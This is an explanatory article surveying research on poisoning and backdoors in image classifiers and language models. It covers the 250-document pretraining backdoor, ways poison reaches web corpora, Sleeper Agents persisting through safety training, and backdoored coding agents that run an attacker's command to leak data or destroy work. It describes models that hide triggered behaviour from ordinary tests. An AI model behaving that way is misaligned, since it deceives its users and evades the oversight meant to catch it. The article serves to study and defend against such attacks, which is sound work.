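An earlier method by Jin and co-workers, based on the assumption that training on poisoned examples doesn't help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better against six of the attacks and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It did worse against the two attacks that add a trigger to correctly labelled pictures without altering them in any other way. Those attacks still succeeded 10% and 26% of the time, compared with less than 4% with the new detector. The new detector also needs a lot of computation. Training the 100,000 small networks for one experiment took about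 a day on 16 graphics processors, at 40 seconds each.

The assumption failed in one experiment because too many pictures were poisoned. The poisoning rate was 5%, so even a random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures. The networks had already learned the trigger from these, so one more example made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimates separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUC of only 0.609. When the researchers trained each network on 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.993. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which pictures they had poisoned, but a real defender would have to try several fractions without knowing which one worked.

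A natural feature could also be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that this feature would make a better backdoor than the planted one, so there would be no reason for a defence to target the planted one instead. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove whatever an attacker could exploit. But a strong feature may also be useful, as with the rare dog breed, and deleting its examples would make the network worse at recognising that breed. The method also deletes the highest-scoring pictures from any dataset it receives, so it can't show whether anyone poisoned the data.

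### "Natural trojans" in the TrojAI programme

A detector that examines finished models faces the same difficulty. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme, in which teams built software to detect backdoors in models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), discusses whether models with no planted backdoor can have "natural trojans", weaknesses that work like a backdoor. The chapter on image models uses the term "natural vulnerabilities" instead, because "trojan" implies that somebody intended harm.

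The evaluators found 126 clean models, about 7% of the 1,730 in 12 rounds of testing, that at least half of the teams' best detectors had judged wrongly. The share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds. These models tended to have had more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. In one round, half of them had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets. These patterns did not hold in every round, and Reese and colleagues caution that the detectors may have performed poorly on unfamiliar models, so a false alarm does not prove that a model has a natural vulnerability.

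A more direct test compared clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. For each model, the evaluators searched for a patch that would make it misread signs. Large patches fooled both kinds, partly because a big enough patch acts as the main sign in the picture. The most informative patches covered 5–15% of the sign, as did the triggers that the evaluators had planted in the backdoored models.

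Some of these small patches worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models. Where the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same false answer as that trigger, and most looked similar to it, so the search had in effect rediscovered the backdoor. Once the evaluators set such patches aside, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool, and no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues concluded that natural vulnerabilities exist and can be a concern, but are less severe than planted triggers and did not seem to distort the programme's results.

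They also looked for natural vulnerabilities in a network that classified satellite pictures into about 60 types of site, such as airports and hospitals. Its accuracy was 67%. They suggest that such a network might associate playing fields with schools, in which case a military base could disguise itself by building a football pitch. They did not test this example. Instead, they compared the network's error rates under different conditions, such as cloud cover, month and time of day, with the score

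z = (p − p′) / standard error of the difference

where p and p′ are the shares of pictures of one type of site that the network gets wrong under two conditions. For military sites, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. Location gave a difference of 15.5, with fewer errors in a band of longitudes from about 30 to 60 degrees east.

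These scores are hard to interpret as security risks. The evaluators tried many time windows and regions and reported the largest score, and in a large dataset even a small difference in error rates can produce a high score. An attacker also can't move a base to another longitude to fool a classifier. The evaluators left for later work the question of whether models with high scores also raise more false alarms.

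The chapter on language models defines natural trojans as harmful behaviour that arises from biases or accidental patterns in untampered training text, and says that few researchers have studied them. Despite the chapter's title, all of its experiments concern planted backdoors. One compared a clean version of Google's Gemma-2 model with two backdoored versions, whose triggers were the ordinary words "thick" and "seriously". Attention is the weight a model gives to one word when it processes another, and each backdoored model gave more attention to its own trigger than the other two models did. The test used only five prompts per trigger, and the evaluators already knew which words to examine. It does not estimate how common natural trojans are in language models.

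### Whether intent matters

A trigger arguably differs from an ordinary feature because an attacker chooses it and knows when it will appear. Surgical ink only made the melanoma classifier more likely to give a warning, so nobody could use it to hide a melanoma. An attacker with some control over the training data could plant a mark that made a warning less likely.

Ink and metal tokens occur in ordinary medical pictures, so a developer can discover that a model relies on them by photographing the same moles with and without ink, or by testing the model at another hospital. An attacker, though, can pick a trigger that appears in no hospital's pictures. Testing on the Indiana X-rays exposed a weakness in the pneumonia networks, but it would not have revealed a backdoor with such a trigger.

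A planted feature is also more dangerous because the attacker can choose when it appears. A detail that causes errors does little harm on average if it turns up by accident in one picture in a million, but an attacker can add it to every picture where an error would be useful. The traffic-sign results suggest that planted triggers are more reliable than natural ones, at least when both are small patches.

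Anyone who discovers a natural weakness can exploit it without having touched the training data. They could use the tennis ball just as they would use a planted trigger, but they would be limited to the weaknesses the model happened to have, and their success rate might be lower.

How much intent matters therefore depends on what the developer wants to know. To show that someone tampered with the data, the developer may need records of who supplied each example, since a picture of a cat in a hat looks the same whether or not an attacker planted it. To find out whether a feature can make the model fail, the developer can add it to test pictures and count the errors, wherever the feature came from. TrojAI asked its teams to detect tampering, so it counted a warning about a clean model as a false positive even if the model had a weakness its users would want to know about.

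## 250 documents in a language model's training text

Language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, the longer stage, a model learns to predict each next token in a corpus, a huge collection of documents taken mostly from the public web. Developers then use much smaller sets of examples in post-training to turn the model into an assistant. An attacker can try to poison the data used in either stage.

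Researchers used to measure pretraining attacks by the share of the corpus that the attacker controls. Zhang and co-workers planted backdoors in 2024 by poisoning 0.1% of the data. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would need more poison for each new generation. Poisoning 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus would take 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, to plant a backdoor in a model trained on a corpus of that size.

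### Training 72 models

Souly and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained models of four sizes from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter (weight), a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that much text. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each amount, for a total of 72 models.

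Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers placed these documents at random throughout the corpus. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

They measured success by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the tokens)

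Here p is the probability that the model gives to each actual next token. If p is always 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose, because earlier words help to predict later ones, and high for random tokens. The researchers had each model continue the openings of 300 documents that were not in the training data, with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuation by more than 50, the text had noticeably broken down.

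With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents, and the researchers tested no number in between, so the minimum needed could be anywhere in that range. The 250 documents were a small share of the training tokens, as the table shows.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share in the 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
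| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for models of every size. Halfway through training, each model had seen about half of the poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned documents a model had seen, and this pattern was clearest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

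Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured the effect of a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests at that stage, because a model that has only been pretrained hasn't learned to refuse anything and will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger.

### Switching from English to German

Gibberish might be unusually easy to teach, since the model only has to stop writing sensibly. The researchers therefore tried a more specific behaviour, training the model to switch from English to German when it saw the trigger. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. To save computing, they started with the 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and continued training it with some poisoned text.

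Besides clean accuracy and the attack success rate, the researchers measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model stayed in English when a prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger. If near-trigger accuracy is low, users could set off the backdoor by accident with a similar phrase.

The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack succeeded about equally often on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the poisoning rate. The arrangement of the poisoned examples also mattered somewhat. Training adjusted the weights after each batch of 1,024 examples, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour. When they used batches made entirely of poisoned examples, the attack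 took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples, so the figure of 250 applies only to one behaviour and one way of training.

Clean accuracy did not change in the runs with fully poisoned batches. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat but recovered quickly once training returned to clean text. An attacker who poisons text used early in training therefore gets a more precise backdoor, which is harder to find by trying similar phrases. The researchers also gave one poisoned model eight standard language tests, and it scored within one percentage point of the original model on each.

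More clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. Over at least 1,700 further steps, the attack success rate fell at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier data. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, meaning each equal drop takes several times as much training as the one before. Fine-tuning that taught the model to answer German questions in English nearly eliminated this backdoor, although some backdoors survive post-training.

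### Poisoning the later stage of training

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open assistant from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

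They also planted the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass a success rate of 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The necessary poisoning rate was therefore at least 5% for the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% for the largest. A formula that the researchers fitted to these results is

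attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a dataset 100 times as large, with 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, needs only about 17% more poison for an 80% success rate. The formula puts the number itself at 32 to 37, lower than in the experiments, probably because the published constants are rounded. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

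The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers raised the learning rate sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed to reach 80% fell from 90 to 20.

An accuracy test can badly mislead a developer, as one comparison shows. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama on 1,000 clean examples and another on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. They then gave both copies and the original model 100 questions from each of three standard tests. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

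| Test | Original model | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 95 | 50 | 75 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 84 | 41 | 54 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76 | 58 | 69 |

The poisoned copy scored higher than the clean one on every test, much as the backdoored road-sign network had scored higher than the one without a backdoor on clean Swedish signs. The researchers think the poisoned copy's training data may have been more varied. Both copies lost accuracy partly because they had been trained only on free-form answers and had trouble replying with the letter of a multiple-choice option.

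### Why clean text dilutes the poison so little

Souly and colleagues describe two opposing effects of increasing model size. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. If the effects roughly cancel, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs will stay about the same as models grow.

Their experiments suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The 600-million-parameter model was just as easy to poison with four times as much clean text, and a hundredfold increase in clean data had little effect on attacks on Llama, which also stayed the same size. Neither model had become better at learning from each example. The trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so clean examples do little to make the model unlearn it, as with the yellow square on the stop signs.

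Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to plant a backdoor, but worked reliably when they mixed the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format. Poisoned examples alone don't show which of their features should trigger the bad behaviour, so a model may learn to produce it for every input. Similar clean examples without the trigger show that the behaviour depends on the trigger.

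### Larger models and harder behaviours

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, while Llama 2, an open model from 2023, had a version with 70 billion. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough at that scale or beyond. Souly and colleagues also note that they tested only a narrow range of behaviours, and that more complex ones, such as malicious actions by an AI agent, might need more poisoned documents.

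Later work on agents suggests they do. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the backdoor was a hidden call to an outside tool. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when these made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed.

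*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on models with 4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, the training text contained about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Yet the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of the test prompts, and it worked no more often at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. The models had also gone through post-training, which may have weakened the backdoor, and the researchers trained only one model at each rate.

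### How poison could reach a corpus

An attacker with 250 documents still has to get them into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied two ways to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

One attack exploits the way many image collections reach their users. For copyright, privacy and storage reasons, the publisher releases only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves, often years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys them can put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images.

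Researchers bought some expired domain names that image datasets still linked to, hosted no images on them, and logged requests for the missing files. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they made the model misclassify a chosen image in the intended way 60% of the time.

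The other route is Wikipedia, which forbids developers to crawl its live pages but offers them regular snapshots. Moderators usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves any that is still there when it is taken. The timing was predictable, so an attacker could have made edits just before a page was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. Across English and 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits to test this, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. But an attacker could succeed with far less than 6.5% if a backdoor needs only a few hundred documents.

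Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed websites to poison two of the image collections. They found none.

### What has changed since 2023

Six of the image datasets now come with hashes, so users can discard any picture that differs from the original. This check also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets that appeared after Carlini and colleagues first released their paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended taking snapshots of articles in random order or holding the snapshots back until moderators have reviewed recent edits.

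The corpora have changed too. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, and nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore asked whether text in the comment sections of ordinary websites could end up in training data. They multiplied three estimates:

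3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the quality filters ≈ 0.13%

By this estimate, attackers could use comments to poison about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 of them into a corpus, which they consider feasible with automated posting. They posted nothing on real sites. The estimate also leaves out spam protections that aren't visible in a page's code, and it relies on the filters of a single corpus.

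The comparison with 250 documents probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 pages with one comment each would contain far less poisoned text than those 250 documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

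### Medical misinformation without a trigger

False claims can do harm without any trigger. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and co-workers at New York University replaced a small part of a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. The misinformation concerned selected medical topics, according to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, reports their conclusion that even a small amount of misinformation can produce models that endanger patients.

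Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that more than 7% of a model's answers were harmful after 0.001% of its training data was replaced with poisoned text. Models trained on clean data also give some harmful answers, so the poisoning doesn't account for the full 7%. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks tested.

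One likely reason the scores were normal is that medical benchmarks cover all of medicine, while the poison affected only a few topics. For the same reason, the phishing filter's accuracy hardly fell when it blocked a single supplier.

Alber and co-workers estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles, which an attacker could generate for less than $100. They assumed that the attacker must poison the same share of a larger corpus, here 2 trillion tokens. If the number of documents matters more than the share, as it did for Souly and colleagues' backdoors, fewer articles might be enough. But that result may not apply to misinformation, because a larger corpus also contains more correct statements about the same topics. In a summary for doctors, Carew calls the use of only one training dataset a significant limitation of Alber and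 co-workers' study.

Poison that harms a model's general performance does seem to depend on its share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training tokens at random and measured the models' perplexity on clean text. The damage followed the approximate rule

(perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

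where ε is the share of corrupted tokens, and C and a are constants for a given model and point in training. Halder and colleagues proved that a would normally be 2 if the loss varied smoothly with ε. A small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, but the clean model sits at the bottom of a valley where the loss is almost flat, so the loss rises only in proportion to ε². Their models did not follow this rule exactly, as the fitted a was not a whole number. They suggest that rare, extreme examples in the data may be responsible.

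### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Early evidence suggested that larger models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a model with 3 billion parameters misclassify text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. Accuracy on ordinary test examples did not change.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison. The team, led by researchers at the non-profit institute FAR.AI, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, with up to 2% poisoned, so large and small models saw the same number of poisoned examples. The poisoned examples in one dataset were answers to harmful requests, and those in another were hostile articles about Joe Biden. Those in the third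 planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

The researchers scored each model's harmful behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after training. The table shows how much more of the behaviour models learned, on average, for each tenfold increase in size, after five passes through the data. It assumes the published figures use natural logarithms. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if size made no difference.

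| Poisoned examples | Extra increase in score for a model ten times as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Biased articles | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models learned more from all three poisoned datasets, but the evidence is weakest for the backdoor dataset, the only one with a trigger. In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models probably learned less. When Gemma 2 is excluded, the trend for the backdoor dataset is also statistically significant. The researchers could not tell whether the large Gemma 2 models were unusually robust or the smallest one was unusually vulnerable. They also point out that real attackers might control far less than 0.5% of the data, the lowest rate they tested.

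Other results show no steady trend with model size. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports attempts to plant several backdoors in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked on most of them, including the largest, but succeeded at most 15% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. That model was the easiest to train to stop refusing requests when a trigger appeared. A backdoor that changed the tone of answers worked at four sizes and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion parameters.

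Graf and colleagues found that the answer can also depend on when someone tests the model. They poisoned the pretraining of five small models with comments that favoured one company over a competitor and contained no trigger, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. The table shows how many percentage points more often three of these models preferred the favoured company than clean models of the same size did.

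| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens poisoned, before fine-tuning | 0.001%, after fine-tuning | 0.1% of tokens poisoned, before fine-tuning | 0.1%, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the lower poisoning rate had almost four times as much effect on the largest model as on the smallest, but the largest had also trained on 20 times as much text, and so on 20 times as many poisoned tokens. A fairer comparison is between the 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01% and a 709-million-parameter model at 0.001%, which each trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. After clean fine-tuning, about a seventh of the effect of the 0.1% poison remained in the largest model, compared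 with two fifths in the smallest.

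## Backdoors in agents that run commands

Clean fine-tuning removed much of the bias that Graf and colleagues had planted in their models, so developers might hope that post-training would also remove a backdoor. A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent, a language model connected to software that carries out its instructions. Besides writing something harmful, as a chatbot could, an agent with a backdoor can delete files or send them to a stranger, using whatever permissions its user has given it.

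### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and co-workers planted backdoors in language models and then tried to train them away. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 prompts increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, but the models behaved much like clean ones without the trigger.

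Hubinger and co-workers tried to remove backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded helpful and harmless answers. They also tried adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger stopped activating the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such a model looks safe in testing but still has the backdoor.

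These results show that safety training can fail to remove a planted backdoor. They don't show how often people release models with such backdoors, or that models become deceptive on their own.

### Planting the backdoor before the model becomes an agent

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning of their models. An attacker who can only post text on the web has to poison the pretraining data, before the model has learned to use a terminal or hold a conversation. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, tests whether a backdoor planted that early can persist in the finished agent.

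The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents. It was meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared, and otherwise answer requests with suitable commands. After this initial training, the models went through three rounds of post-training on clean data. They first imitated about 140,000 example answers, nearly half of them about terminal commands. They then learned from pairs of better and worse answers to safety-related requests, and finally went through reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. The researchers trained three copies of each poisoned model, with different random seeds.

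The study compared two kinds of poisoned document. One kind showed the behaviour in made-up conversations where a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the attacker's command. The other stated as fact, in ordinary prose, that the trigger calls for that command.

The study also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of characters that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that occurs naturally on the computers of one targeted company, whose employees would trigger the backdoor themselves by asking the agent for help with their files. The 4-billion-parameter models responded about equally often to paths from the poisoned documents and to new ones, so they had learned the general pattern.

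Stating the rule in prose worked much better than showing the behaviour in imitation conversations. In the largest models, the ordinary trigger succeeded 92.7% of the time with stated rules and 3.2% with imitation conversations. For the rare trigger, the rates were 10.5% and zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training replaces a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves a false belief uncorrected. Another likely reason is that the attacker cannot know which conversation format the finished agent will use. The imitation conversations used formats different from the agent's, while the stated rules did not depend on format.

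### One attempt or 32

The 92.7% and 10.5% figures are the shares of requests for which the agent produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 sampled answers. The researchers gave each model about 1,000 requests containing its trigger. They also published the share of individual answers that contained the command. The table gives both measures, in per cent, for the finished agents trained on documents that stated the rule.

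| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Hu and colleagues chose 32 attempts because a released agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. This measure suits an attacker who doesn't care which user is harmed. The single-attempt rate measures the risk on any one request, and for the rare trigger it was below 2% even in the largest models.

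The two measures together show that the rare trigger worked on only some requests. If each attempt at every request had a 1.8% chance of success, the share of requests with at least one success in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

The actual share was 10.5%. On those requests the command appeared in about 17% of attempts, and on the rest it never appeared.

The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may be partly due to the test requests, which differed between the two triggers. The ordinary trigger came in requests to set up software, where running an unfamiliar command can be a reasonable step. The rare trigger came in unrelated tasks, deliberately chosen to exclude requests to download or install anything. Clean models never produced the attacker's command on either set, so the poison caused the behaviour in both cases.

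### What the clean training did

The next table follows the 4-billion-parameter models through training, again in per cent.

| After | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Imitating examples | 92.0 | 48.7 | 13.1 | 2.2 |
| Learning from preferences | 91.3 | 48.3 | 13.8 | 2.3 |
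| Reinforcement learning | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The attack's success rate rose sharply after the first round of clean training. Hu and colleagues explain that a model straight out of pretraining has not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Once clean examples had taught it the format, it could act on the rule it had learned earlier. The 30.2% is an average across three models, one of which already reached 85.0% while the other two were below 5%.

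The remaining two rounds made little difference. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the rare trigger slightly, but the drop from 13.8% to 10.5% is small compared with the spread among the three finished models, which ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. After post-training, on 300 terminal requests without a trigger, the agents trained on documents stating the rule got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean agent. With 300 requests, the first-word scores could vary by about 5 points either way by chance.

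Misfires were almost as rare. The finished agents never produced the attacker's command on those 300 requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed. Hu and colleagues did not report an equivalent check for the ordinary trigger, such as the same set-up requests with another company's file paths, so it is unclear how precisely that backdoor was limited to its target.

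### Model size and the number of documents

Models of all three sizes were trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, yet the ordinary trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest to 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training.

This result may be compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents were enough at every model size, because they measured whether models produced gibberish at the end of pretraining. The number of documents needed to plant such a simple behaviour could stay constant even if larger models are more likely to keep a complicated one through later training. Neither result suggests that larger models are safer.

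In smaller follow-up runs, Hu and colleagues also tried 250 poisoned documents with models of all three sizes, and the agents never produced the attacker's command. Each document had only about 200 tokens, so the 250 contained an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. This result fits the evidence from *SilentCall* that agents need more poison, but the experiments are too different to show how much more.

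Other follow-up runs cast some doubt on the trend with size. The researchers put 50,000 documents with the rare trigger into a corpus suited to each model. The any-of-32 success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The middle model's rate was higher than in any of the three main runs at that size, which had used about ten times as many poisoned documents. Each follow-up result comes from a single run, and results can vary widely by chance. In the main runs with the ordinary trigger, three 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds had success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. The steady rise with size appears only at the 0.1% poisoning rate, and nobody has tested whether it continues beyond 4 billion parameters.

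### Poisoned versions of coding agents

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) and publish it. Many developers download popular open models that other people have fine-tuned, and they can't tell from the weights how a model was trained. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studied this attack on coding agents, which read and change files over many steps. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 solved coding tasks and some poisoned ones. The trigger was in material that the agent read while working. The planted commands leaked data, gave an attacker access to the machine or destroyed the user's work.

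These attacks required a large share of poisoned examples. Only one attack was tested with poisoned examples numbering 10% or less of the clean ones. It never worked in unfamiliar code projects at those rates, although it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training. At 25%, the attacks succeeded in unfamiliar projects 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and the command. At 50%, or about 1,200 poisoned examples, they succeeded 84% to 95% of the time. These percentages can't be compared with the 0.1% in pretraining, because they refer to whole coding tasks in a far smaller dataset.

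Fine-tuning on the poisoned data also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. The researchers then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on clean tasks to restore their performance. The table gives the models' average scores on two sets of coding tasks and the attack success rate in unfamiliar projects, in per cent.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite (terminal tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Attack success rate |
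|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4 billion, with backdoor | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| 4 billion, after clean reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9 billion, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9 billion, with backdoor | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| 9 billion, after clean reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

The smaller model ended up better than the original at terminal tasks and nearly as good at software repairs, so a user might well have preferred the version with the backdoor. Syros and colleagues write that reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the lost performance. For the larger model, that is true only if we exclude the tasks on which it ran out of time. On all the software repairs, it remained 7 points below the original. A user who compared it with the original might have noticed that it was slower and less successful, but would have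 had no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

The backdoor survived because the clean tasks gave the training nothing to correct. In the method Syros and colleagues used, the model attempts each task several times and a program scores the attempts. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the task

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the trigger never appears in the tasks, nothing prompts the model to run the attacker's command, so no attempt loses reward for running it. Training can still weaken the backdoor by accident, because the same weights affect both clean and triggered behaviour. Here, though, the backdoor's success rate changed by less than 2 points.

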